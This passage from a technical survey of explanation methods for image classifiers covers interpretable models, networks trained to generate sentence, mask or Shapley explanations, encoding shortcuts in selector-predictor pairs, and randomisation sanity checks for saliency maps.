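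She recommends using a model that people can read directly. A model with three rules based on age and past crimes predicted arrests as accurately as COMPAS. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal that nobody should deploy a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

The argument from disagreement is weaker than the argument about features. One answer to it is Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Another is to measure a surrogate's fit near each photograph instead of relying on an overall average. Neither answers the argument about features, because the two-question tree for network A agrees with the network everywhere and still contains nothing that corresponds to h1 or h2.

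A readable replacement is also harder to find for an image classifier than for COMPAS. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but maintains that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Frosst and Hinton's results with trees are evidence against a simple replacement even for handwritten digits, and Jeanneret and colleagues' more readable transformer was somewhat less accurate than ordinary ones.

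A surrogate can still be useful for finding faults if its user treats the result as a hypothesis. LIME highlighted the snow, which suggested that the classifier relied on the background. Anyone with access to the classifier could test this by pasting a husky into a snowy scene and a wolf onto grass, then checking the classifier's own predictions.

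## Training a second network to produce the explanation

An explanation network produces an explanation directly, as a sentence, a mask or a small set of features, whereas a surrogate model has to be read by a person before it explains anything. Once trained, the network usually needs one forward pass per photograph, while RISE needs thousands. The hard part is training it, because it learns to produce whatever its developers reward, and nobody has a collection of correct explanations to train it on.

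### Justification and introspection

The explanation network that Bau and colleagues cited in 2020 writes sentences about birds. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced the network, distinguishes two kinds of explanation that such a sentence could give. An *introspection* explanation describes how the model determined its output, as in "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". A *justification* explanation describes how the visible evidence fits the output, as in "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes". For network A, "h1 is 1, h2 is 0.5 and the score is the difference" would be introspection, and "both patches are lit" would be justification.

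"Generating Visual Explanations" focuses on justifying a classifier's decision rather than describing how the classifier reached it, because justifications may be more useful to people who don't know how computer vision systems work. Its generated sentences deliberately leave out the classifier's units, whereas some later networks describe a unit's activations in words.

"Generating Visual Explanations" argues that a justification must be both true of the photograph and specific to the class. A description such as "a large bird with a white neck and a black back" may be true of a western grebe, but it also fits a Laysan albatross. A definition lists features typical of the species, whether or not the bird in the photograph shows them. The grebe's red eye meets both requirements because it is visible in the photograph and distinguishes the grebe from the albatross.

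### How the network writes a sentence

The system starts from a classifier that identifies 84% of birds correctly. The sentence network consists of two stacked LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of what came before. It works as follows:

1. The classifier processes the photograph. The sentence network takes 8,192 numbers from the classifier's last layer but one, along with the predicted species.
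2. The first LSTM receives the previous word of the sentence, or a start marker.
3. The second LSTM receives the output of the first, the 8,192 features and the species. It assigns a probability to every word that could come next.
4. The system draws a word from these probabilities and returns to step 2, until it draws an end marker.

The explanation network receives the species as a list of numbers. To obtain this list, Hendricks and colleagues trained another LSTM to write sentences about the photographs, then averaged its internal state over the training sentences for each species. This information can prevent mistakes. For example, if the explanation network can't distinguish a red eye from a red eyebrow, the species may indicate which is more likely.

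The dataset contains 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, with five sentences for each photograph. Hendricks and colleagues kept some of the photographs for validation and testing and trained the network on the rest. The people who wrote the sentences were describing the birds and had not been asked to explain a classification, so a sentence such as "This is a white bird with grey wings" is valid even though it fits several species.

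The first part of the training objective, the relevance loss, teaches the network to reproduce these sentences word by word:

L<sub>R</sub> = −(1/N) × Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> log p(w<sub>t+1</sub> | w<sub>0</sub>, …, w<sub>t</sub>, I, C)

Here I is the image, C is the species, w<sub>t</sub> is the word at position t of a human-written sentence, and N is the number of examples in the batch. (The paper omits the minus sign, but minimising the loss requires it.) The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to each word the person wrote. The loss treats a common phrase such as "black wings" the same as a distinctive one.

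### Rewarding sentences that identify the species

The second part of the objective favours distinctive sentences. Hendricks and colleagues trained a separate LSTM to guess the species from a human-written sentence alone, then stopped updating it. During training, the sentence network writes a sentence w̃, and its reward is the probability that this sentence classifier gives to the correct species:

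R<sub>D</sub>(w̃) = p(C | w̃)

The network minimises L<sub>R</sub> − λ × E[R<sub>D</sub>(w̃)], where λ weights the reward and E is the average over the sentences w̃ the network might write.

The sentence classifier never receives the photograph, so any information about the species has to come from the sentence. If the sentence is vague enough to fit many species, the classifier spreads its probability over all of them and the reward is low. The reward applies to the sentence as a whole, so common features can earn a high reward in combination. Many birds are black and many have red eyes, but an all-black bird with a bright red eye is probably a bronzed cowbird.

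Ordinary backpropagation can't train the network on this reward, because drawing a word is an abrupt choice with no gradient. Hendricks and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, which relies on the identity

∇E[R<sub>D</sub>(w̃)] = E[R<sub>D</sub>(w̃) × ∇log p(w̃)]

The network generates a sentence, receives the reward, and adjusts its weights to make that sentence more probable, in proportion to the reward. If "a black bird" receives a reward of 0.05 and "a black bird with a red eye" receives 0.5, the second sentence counts ten times as much in the update. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the vaguer sentence becomes rarer over time.

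The sentence classifier identified the species for only 22% of the human-written sentences in a validation set, compared with 0.5% expected from guessing. Its accuracy was 59% for sentences from the finished network. The network receives the species as an input and can earn the reward by repeating phrases typical of that species, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that its sentences contain more evidence from the photograph.

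### What the ablations and the bird watchers showed

Hendricks and colleagues compared five versions of the network to see what each component contributed. CIDEr measures how many phrases a generated sentence shares with the human sentences for the same photograph, giving rare phrases more weight. Class similarity is the same measure applied to all the human sentences for the species. Class rank is the position of the correct species when all 200 are ordered by similarity, so a lower number is better.

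| Version | Receives | Reward | CIDEr | Class similarity | Class rank | Bird watchers' average rank (1 is best, 5 worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Species | No | 43.8 | 42.6 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Description | Image | No | 42.0 | 35.3 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Explanation-label | Image and species | No | 44.7 | 40.9 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Explanation-discriminative | Image | Yes | 51.9 | 43.6 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
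| Full explanation | Image and species | Yes | 56.7 | 52.3 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

The full version scored best on every measure. The reward improved the automatic scores, raising CIDEr from 44.7 to 56.7 when the network also received the species.

The last column shows the average rank from two experienced bird watchers, who ranked the five sentences for each of 91 random photographs by how well they explained the classification. The full version averaged 2.78, against 3.11 for plain description. This difference is small, since the averages of two versions would typically differ by about 0.2 if the rankings were random. The version with the reward but without the species had the worst average, 3.22, despite the second-best CIDEr.

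The paper's text says the bird watchers ranked the description version second, but by its own figures the definition version was second. The definition version never receives the image and writes the same sentence for every bird of a species. The bird watchers found this fixed sentence nearly as good an explanation as one written for the photograph. They were judging plausibility, since they knew about birds but had no information about what the classifier had relied on.

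### Giving the network the wrong species

Hendricks and colleagues also gave the finished network a photograph of one species and the name of another. When they labelled a cliff swallow a painted bunting, the network wrote that it had a red belly and a blue head, colours that were absent from the photograph. When they gave a Baltimore oriole the same false label, the network wrote exactly the same sentence as it had for a real painted bunting, describing a red belly, a green head and a yellow throat. Hendricks and colleagues point out that red and yellow are close to the oriole's yellow-orange, which suggests that the photograph still had some influence.

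Other examples support that. The definition version described every downy woodpecker as having a red spot on its head, while the full version mentioned the spot for a bird that had one and left it out for a bird that didn't.

The sentence network gets the species name, here "painted bunting", from the classifier. If the classifier is wrong, the sentence network may support the wrong name by citing features that aren't in the photograph. A user who checks the photograph could notice that a red belly is missing, but would have more trouble checking a subtle feature such as the shape of the beak.

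A sentence that accurately describes the photograph may still misstate why the classifier chose a species. The sentence network is not given any information about how the classifier gets from its 8,192 features to a species. If two classifiers computed the same features and named the same species but weighted the features differently, the network would produce the same sentence for both.

### Tying the words to the classifier's score

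More recent systems try to make the words depend on what drove the prediction. Some of them choose texts from a list instead of writing them. They use CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as lists of numbers and gives similar lists to an image and a text that match. A method called Text-To-Concept converts a classifier's features into CLIP's format and looks for the closest texts. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes a photograph that a classifier labeled "cat", for which Text-To-Concept returned "cushions", which are visible but are not what makes the animal a cat. The paper's own method, TEXTER, first makes a picture that isolates the features most important to the prediction, then looks for texts that match this picture. For the same photograph, it returned "whisker spots".

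Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, object that both methods still choose texts by similarity and never measure whether the text has any bearing on the class score. For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, the two methods returned "feeding on ground" and "birdseed", which fit many birds. Their method, FaithTrace, scores each candidate text by its influence on the prediction:

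1. A language model lists typical features of the class, and a vision-language model lists features of the photograph.
2. A linear formula, Wz + b, converts the classifier's features z into CLIP's format.
3. For each text t, FaithTrace finds the direction v<sub>t</sub> in which z would have to move to match the text better.
4. It calculates how fast the class score y<sub>c</sub> rises in that direction, and returns the texts with the highest rates.

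The influence score is ∇<sub>z</sub>y<sub>c</sub> · v<sub>t</sub> / |v<sub>t</sub>|, where v<sub>t</sub> is the gradient of the similarity between Wz + b and the text. For the brambling, FaithTrace returned "orange mottled plumage", which is distinctive of the species.

With a ResNet-50, moving towards FaithTrace's top text would lower the class score for 3.6% of the images, compared with 25.4% for TEXTER's and 39.0% for Text-To-Concept's. This comparison favours FaithTrace because FaithTrace picks texts by the same score that the test measures.

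The score is also limited by its use of a gradient. It shows that more of a feature would raise the class score, even if the photograph lacks that feature. In a ResNet, the class score is a weighted sum of the final features, so the gradient is the same for every photograph. The photograph affects the result only through the direction v<sub>t</sub> and the list of candidates, and part of that list comes from the class name alone. FaithTrace could therefore describe plumage that a bird doesn't have, much as the 2016 network did with the painted bunting.

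### Checking that a sentence carries the answer

Two other systems write new sentences and use additional losses to tie them to the classifier. CAuSE, by Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), explains classifiers that take both an image and a text, such as one that detects offensive memes. GPT-2, a small language model, writes the explanation. Its first input is the classifier's hidden state, the numbers that the classifier's final layers receive. Another module converts GPT-2's output into a list of numbers, and a copy of the classifier's final layers uses this list to predict the answer.

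Training minimises the sum of four terms. The first measures how much GPT-2's explanations differ from human-written ones. The second and third measure how much the copy's output probabilities and weights differ from those of the original classifier. The fourth uses *interchange interventions*. The researchers run one input through the original and the copy, record the activations of a random 20% of the neurons, and force those neurons to the same values while running a second input. The two networks should still give the same probabilities as each other. This is meant to make the copy react to internal changes as the classifier does, as well as agree with its answers.

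WeNLEX (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) is designed for chest X-rays and writes one explanation for each diagnosis that the classifier predicts. A generator turns each explanation into an X-ray, which the original classifier then processes. One loss compares the features of the real X-ray with the average features of the X-rays generated from all its explanations. A second penalizes generated X-rays that do not lead to the classifier's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. A third keeps the explanations similar to ones from clinicians, and as few as five clinician explanations per diagnosis are enough.

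Both systems address a weakness of the bird sentences, which only had to reveal the species. An explanation that lets the classifier reproduce similar features contains much more of the information in the classifier's features. It could still include details that the classifier encoded but didn't use for the diagnosis.

### Editing the evidence that an explanation cites

A more direct way to test a sentence is to change the thing it mentions. If an explanation attributes the answer to a red eye, a researcher can recolour the eye and run the classifier again. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated this test, which they call EDCT. They applied it to vision-language models, which answer questions about images and explain their own answers, so it involved no second explanation network. The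 test has four stages:

1. Ask the model a question about an image, then ask for the visual feature that led to its answer.
2. Have a language model extract the features that the explanation cites and write an editing instruction for each.
3. Have an image editor change that feature and leave the rest of the image alone.
4. Ask the question again. A language model judges whether the new answer is consistent with the edit, and whether the new explanation reflects it.

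A cited feature passes only if both judgements are positive. On 120 examples, the average share of cited features that passed ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all five that were tested, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

The result depends heavily on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 when Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the features and judged the answers, but 0.56 when Qwen3-235B did both. The drop is as large as Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over the next best model. Changing the image editor made much less difference.

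An explanation can fail the test and still be faithful. In one of the examples that Ding and colleagues give the language model, a man's stethoscope is the reason for the answer "doctor", and the edit replaces it with headphones. The man still wears a white coat, so a model that had relied on both the coat and the stethoscope could reasonably keep its answer. Occlusion has the same problem when two regions are interchangeable.

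### Networks that output a mask

A second network can also learn to draw a saliency map. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, started by defining two regions. The *smallest sufficient region* is the smallest part of the photograph that allows a confident classification by itself. The *smallest destroying region* is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. In a photograph of seals, one seal's face was enough for over 90% confidence, but a much larger region had to be removed before the classifier stopped recognising seals.

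When removed patches are replaced with black, network A from the earlier sections keeps its score only if both patches remain, so its sufficient region is both patches and its destroying region is either one. The other network from those sections outputs the brightness of the brighter patch. When both patches are white, either one is sufficient, and only removing both destroys the score. Comparing the sizes of the regions therefore distinguishes the two networks, which Shapley values could not do for white patches.

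Dabkowski and Gal's objective combines the two regions in one mask M, with values from 0 to 1:

L(M) = λ<sub>1</sub>TV(M) + λ<sub>2</sub>AV(M) − log p<sub>c</sub>(Φ(x, M)) + λ<sub>3</sub>p<sub>c</sub>(Φ(x, 1 − M))<sup>λ<sub>4</sub></sup>

TV is total variation, which keeps the mask smooth, and AV is the mask's average value, which keeps it small. Φ(x, M) keeps the photograph where the mask is 1 and replaces it with another image where the mask is 0. The third term is low when the classifier recognises the class from the kept region, and the fourth is low when the classifier no longer recognises the class after that region is removed. With the combined objective, both small networks get a mask that keeps both patches, so the masks no longer distinguish the two networks.

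Fong and Vedaldi searched for a new mask for every photograph. Dabkowski and Gal instead used 250,000 ImageNet photographs to train a network that produces a mask directly from a photograph and the name of a class. The network makes more than a hundred masks per second and needs the classifier's gradients only during training.

When the class name was always correct during training, the network learned to ignore it and mark the most prominent object. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supplied a false name 30% of the time and, in those cases, applied only the penalty on the mask's size, which made an empty mask the best one. The network could also adapt to a particular replacement image, so they used a strongly blurred copy half of the time and a random colour with added noise otherwise.

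Training with false names doesn't use the classifier, so the masking network learns to produce no mask for a class missing from the photograph. As a side effect, if a classifier mistakes an acoustic guitar for an electric one, a user who asks for the evidence for "electric guitar" may get an empty mask, even though something in the photograph led the classifier to that class.

For the classifier GoogLeNet, boxes drawn around the masking network's masks located the object wrongly in 36.9% of images, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks and 46.3% for a fixed box in the centre. This tests how well the masks locate objects, not whether they mark what the classifier relied on. The masking network contains a ResNet-50 already trained to recognise ImageNet objects, so the masks' sharp outlines may come partly from the ResNet-50 and not from the classifier being explained. Dabkowski and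 Gal acknowledge that the ResNet-50 may have its own biases. It isn't essential, though, because a masking network that started from random weights also produced recognisable outlines in a test on small CIFAR-10 images.

### FastSHAP

Jethani, Sudarshan, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a network to output Shapley values. The obvious way would be to compute exact values for many photographs and use them as training examples, but that is too expensive. FastSHAP turns the regression behind KernelSHAP into a training loss instead:

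L(θ) = E<sub>x</sub> E<sub>S</sub> [v<sub>x</sub>(S) − v<sub>x</sub>(∅) − Σ<sub>i∈S</sub> φ<sub>i</sub>(x; θ)]²

For each training image x, FastSHAP draws a random set of segments S with probability proportional to KernelSHAP's weights. It runs the classifier with only those segments present to get v<sub>x</sub>(S), and compares the result with the sum of the values φ<sub>i</sub> that the explanation network assigned to them. KernelSHAP fits these values from scratch for every image, whereas FastSHAP learns one set of network weights θ for all images.

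The values must also add up to the change in score between the empty and the complete image. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) describes two ways to achieve this. The network can spread any shortfall evenly over its outputs, or the loss can include a penalty for it.

For network A at (1, 0.5), the only sets to draw are the first patch alone and the second patch alone, and both have a score of 0. The loss is then the average of φ<sub>1</sub>² and φ<sub>2</sub>², and the two values must add up to 0.5. The loss is lowest when both values are 0.25. These are the correct Shapley values, although the training never used them. The loss is still 0.0625 there because no two values can match all the scores. A developer therefore can't tell from the loss alone whether the explanation network is accurate, and has to compare its output with Shapley values computed the slow way for a sample of images.

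Jethani and colleagues report that the method estimates Shapley values accurately and is orders of magnitude faster than existing estimators. The Shapley values themselves still depend on what replaces the missing segments.

### Reducing a layer to a few features

Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, attach their explanation network to one layer of the classifier. The network compresses the layer's activations into a few numbers, which they call the explanation space. A linear formula has to reproduce the classifier's predictions from these numbers, as *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes. A person studies each number by viewing which parts of images affect it.

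If the explanation network only had to match network A's predictions, its explanation space could be a single number equal to the score f, which would reproduce every output perfectly but explain nothing. Qi and colleagues therefore train the network as a *sparse reconstruction autoencoder*, which must also rebuild part of the layer's original activations from the few numbers. In network A, a single number can't rebuild both h1 and h2, so this requirement pushes the explanation towards the information in the hidden units. Another term in the loss, the pull-away term, penalises numbers that respond to the same thing.

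This design follows the classifier's computation more closely than a sentence about a bird does, because its only input is the classifier's activations. But each number can combine many units nonlinearly, and the loss does not require it to correspond to a concept that a person would recognise.

### Hiding the answer in the explanation

An explanation network can achieve a low loss by encoding the answer in the explanation. Suppose a selector network receives a photograph and chooses a single pixel to keep. A predictor network receives only that pixel, in its original position, and must classify the photograph as a ski resort or a bedroom. Developers train the two networks together and reward them when the predictor is right.

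The selector and predictor can classify scenes correctly even when the selected pixels show no evidence of the scene. For example, the selector could classify the scene first, then keep only the top left pixel for every ski resort and only the top right pixel for every bedroom. The predictor would learn to identify the scene from the pixel's position and ignore its colour. It would be right whenever the selector was, but the user would get a map that seems to show that one corner of the photograph is enough to identify a ski resort.

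Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found this in L2X, a published method. When L2X could keep only one pixel of a handwritten digit, its predictor classified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, almost as often as a network that received the whole image (97.8%). They also proved that the incentive is general. If the image fully determines the class, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and the loss penalises every additional pixel, then the best solution keeps at most one pixel.

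Such pairs can also leave out a feature that determines which others matter. In one artificial dataset, the eleventh feature determined whether the answer depended on features 1 and 2 or on features 3 to 6. Every correct explanation should include the eleventh feature, but L2X selected it only 24% of the time and INVASE, a similar method, 41%. The predictor can do without this feature because it can infer the rule from which other features were selected.

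The remedy is to train the predictor separately, on pixels chosen at random. Because the choice doesn't depend on the image, the pixels' positions give the predictor no information about it. Jethani and colleagues use this idea in EVAL-X, a predictor for testing other methods' selections, and in REAL-X, a new method whose selector has to work with such a predictor.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
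|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to chance. But EVAL-X is less reliable for very small selections. Each of the 784 pixels has an even chance of being visible in its training images, so practically none of them show only one pixel. Retraining a predictor on the selected pixels, as a test called ROAR does, would not reveal L2X's code, since the new predictor could learn the same code.

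REAL-X also did well on chest X-rays. Two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the selected areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08. But the selectors in these experiments learned from the correct labels, so their maps show which pixels predict the diagnosis. To explain an existing classifier, a developer would have to train the selector on the classifier's predictions instead.

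Dabkowski and Gal instead judge their network's masks with a classifier that was trained beforehand and never changes, so the classifier can't learn a code. The masking network can still exploit the classifier's odd outputs on unnatural images, so they also needed the smoothness penalty and random replacements.

Sentences can have the same problem. The judge of the bird sentences left little room for a private code because it was fixed, had learned from human writing, and received the actual words. CAuSE and WeNLEX leave more room for one. CAuSE predicts the answer from the scores that GPT-2 gives to every word in its vocabulary, including words that never appear in the sentence. WeNLEX generates its X-rays from a numerical representation of the explanation and converts this into words only after training. In both cases, the numbers could carry information that is missing from the words the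 reader sees.

### Choosing the data, the inputs and the reward

The developer of an explanation network has three main choices, and each can separate the explanation from the classifier.

| System | Human-written examples | What the explanation network receives | What the loss rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendricks and colleagues | Five descriptions per image | Classifier's features, predicted species | Human wording, a recognisable species |
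| CAuSE | Explanations of the correct answers | Classifier's hidden state | Human wording, the classifier's answer |
| WeNLEX | As few as five per diagnosis | Classifier's features and predictions, name of the diagnosis | Clinical style, recovery of the features and the prediction |
| Dabkowski and Gal | None | Image, name of a class | A small mask that preserves the class and whose removal destroys it |
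| FastSHAP | None | Image | Agreement with the scores for random sets of segments |
| Qi and colleagues | None | Activations of one layer | The classifier's predictions, partial reconstruction |

Training on human-written examples limits what the explanations can mention. If a classifier relied on a caption strip, an explanation network trained on descriptions of snow and chairlifts would not have learned to mention it. Rio-Torto and colleagues add that training on one human explanation per image assumes that the classifier reasons as people do. This is least likely when the classifier is wrong, and developers looking for faults care most about those cases. Collecting human explanations for every mistake wouldn't help much, because each classifier makes different mistakes.

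The second network's inputs determine what evidence its explanation can use. A network that receives the photograph can describe things the classifier never detected. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues found that a language model trained on the original inputs gave explanations that were not very faithful, so they supplied the hidden state. Even a hidden state may contain information that the final layers ignore. Adding the predicted class makes the explanation more specific, but the network may then just describe what is typical of that class.

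Developers can also train the classifier and the explanation network together. This raised WeNLEX's classification score (the area under the ROC curve) by 2.21%, but the explanations then describe the new classifier rather than the original.

The reward for plausible wording is largely independent of the classifier. Rio-Torto and colleagues trained a version of WeNLEX for patients by replacing the clinicians' examples with simplified ones. The explanations became easier to read although the method stayed the same, so how natural a sentence sounds depends mostly on the examples its developers chose.

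## Testing whether an explanation depends on the network and its evidence

An explanation of a network should change when the network changes, and the regions it marks should matter to the output. A user can check both without knowing the correct explanation. To check the first, the user replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and generates the explanation again. To check the second, the user removes the marked regions and records how much the output falls, which takes many more runs of the network.

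### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the first check as the model parameter randomisation test:

1. Make a saliency map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which computes the class scores, with random numbers, and make the map again for the same image.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
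4. Compare each new map with the original.

They compared the maps by eye and with several measures. *Rank correlation* compares how the two maps order the pixels from least to most important. It is 1 if the orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. It can depend on whether the user first takes absolute values. *Structural similarity* (SSIM) compares small patches at matching positions in the two maps, and is high where their average, contrast and pattern agree.

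The main experiment randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages. Smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing gave similar results.

| Method | What happened to the map | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed, even with all weights random | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed | Fail |
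| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Kept the outline of the object, but the signs changed | Mixed |

Randomising one layer at a time, with the others left as trained, led to the same conclusions. But whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. By structural similarity, its maps for Inception stayed about as close to their originals as guided backpropagation's maps did to theirs.

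In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. Such a network has memorised arbitrary answers and does no better than chance on new images. If a map of a CT scan looks the same after the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed. The guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. This test needs the training data and a full training run, so someone who has only downloaded a network can rarely run it.

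Several of the maps looked like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues showed how this can happen in a network with one convolutional layer, where the output is the sum of all the activations. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby positions have an active ReLU. In an area of even colour the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, and the edge appears in the map even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. A person who sees a crisp outline of a bird may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

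### Why guided backpropagation keeps its picture

Network A shows part of the reason. For the image (1, 0.5), guided backpropagation discards the negative signal that goes to h2, so its map is (1, 0). Changing the weight of h2 in the score from −1 to −5 lowers the score from 0.5 to −1.5 and changes the gradient from (0, 1) to (−4, 5), but the guided map is still (1, 0). Any other negative weight would give the same map, though a positive weight would change it.

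Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed larger networks in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They concluded that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet partly reconstruct the input image in a way that is unrelated to the network's decision. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary of the theory, the result stays the same under certain conditions even when the weights are random. The theory also fits the older observation that guided maps are sharp but differ little from class to class.

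Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, trace the failures of many modified backpropagation rules to a property they call convergence. Rules such as the positive-weights rule of LRP use only non-negative numbers on the way down. Suppose that each layer has two units and that one step down turns a signal (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). One class starts with the signal (1, 0) and another with (0, 1):

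| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) |
| 4 | (41, 40) | (40, 41) |

After four layers, the difference between the two classes' maps is too small to see. Randomising the top layer changes only the starting signal, so it also has little effect on the map. If negative contributions were allowed, and the step were (2a − b, 2b − a), the results after four layers would be (41, −40) and (−40, 41), which are easy to tell apart. Sixt and colleagues point out that the problem affects only methods that modify backpropagation. The plain gradient and methods that treat the network as a black box don't have it, though they may have other faults.

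Researchers have not fully settled whether the maps produced by modified backpropagation methods depend on the network. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that earlier theories describe the known behaviour of these methods but predict nothing new. It also notes that the methods have helped researchers detect spurious correlations, which would be odd if their maps contained no information about the network. It argues that the maps represent input information that the network used, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores for the inputs.

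### Why integrated gradients keeps the outline and loses the signs

Integrated gradients multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. That difference doesn't depend on the network's weights. Suppose three pixels have brightness 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the baseline is black, and a trained network's average gradients are 1, −1 and 1. The attributions are 0.1, −0.5 and 1. If a random network has average gradients of −1, 1 and −1, the attributions become −0.1, 0.5 and −1. The absolute values are the same, so their rank correlation is 1, even though every sign is reversed. Over many random networks, some signs match and others don't, so the correlation of the signed values averages near zero.

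In the results for Inception, the correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the bird stayed visible in the map for several more stages. A user who displays absolute values therefore hides the part of the map that responded. Sundararajan and Taly had already shown, in reply to an earlier paper by Adebayo and colleagues, that integrated gradients passes the test if the user keeps the signs.

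Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of the multiplication by leaving it out. Without it, the maps from an Inception network looked random after about three stages of randomization, and their structural similarity to the original was roughly half that of the usual version. For a text classifier, both versions changed as soon as the first layer was random. The numbers that represent a word have no visible outline to preserve, and the user adds them up into one value per word. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend making both versions, although their comparison used only ten photographs.

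### Replies to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can determine whether a saliency method passes a test that compares its maps for trained and random networks. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network ought to rely on the digit and a random network will also respond to it. The two networks' maps can then agree even if the saliency method works perfectly. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may cause the same problem.

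They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes also a shape, and separate networks learned to name the digit or the shape, each with 99% accuracy. In another, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, marking the relevant object for the trained networks and both objects for a random network. The plain gradient also passed.

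The evidence is mainly example maps, with no averages over a test set, but it does show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. For an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the case Adebayo and colleagues tested, the map still looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful method must depend on the network, but conclude that this requirement is too weak to choose between methods.

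Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomisation test can also rank methods in the wrong order. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they put blurred patches in place of the 30 regions that each map marked most strongly and recorded how the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the randomisation test, guided backpropagation had done worse than all three of those methods.

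One cause is that noise scores well. Part of the formula for structural similarity is

(2σ<sub>AB</sub> + C) / (σ<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup> + C)

where σ<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> and σ<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup> are the variances of the two patches, σ<sub>AB</sub> is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the similarity is close to its minimum. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers each time would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

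The other cause is that randomising a network from the top layer down preserves much of its behaviour. The lower layers still respond strongly to a face and weakly to a lake. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two equally large groups of activations, one ten times as strong as the other. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. The face will therefore usually dominate the randomised network's output too, and a faithful map should still mark it. The effect can be larger in networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. After Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones.

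They agree that changing the weights should change the explanation, and recommend using the test only to check whether it does. A user could reasonably reject a method whose map doesn't change at all, but shouldn't prefer one method to another because its map changed more.

Hedström and colleagues have since proposed a cheaper version, which *REPEAT* (2024) used because the layer-by-layer test takes so much computation. It compares only the trained network with a fully random one, and asks whether the map became more complex, which roughly means more disordered. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula as

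(complexity with random weights − complexity with trained weights) / complexity with trained weights

If the complexity rises from 4 to 5, the score is 0.25, and a high positive score is better. Pure noise scores about zero because it is equally complex both times, so this version removes the advantage that Binder and colleagues found.

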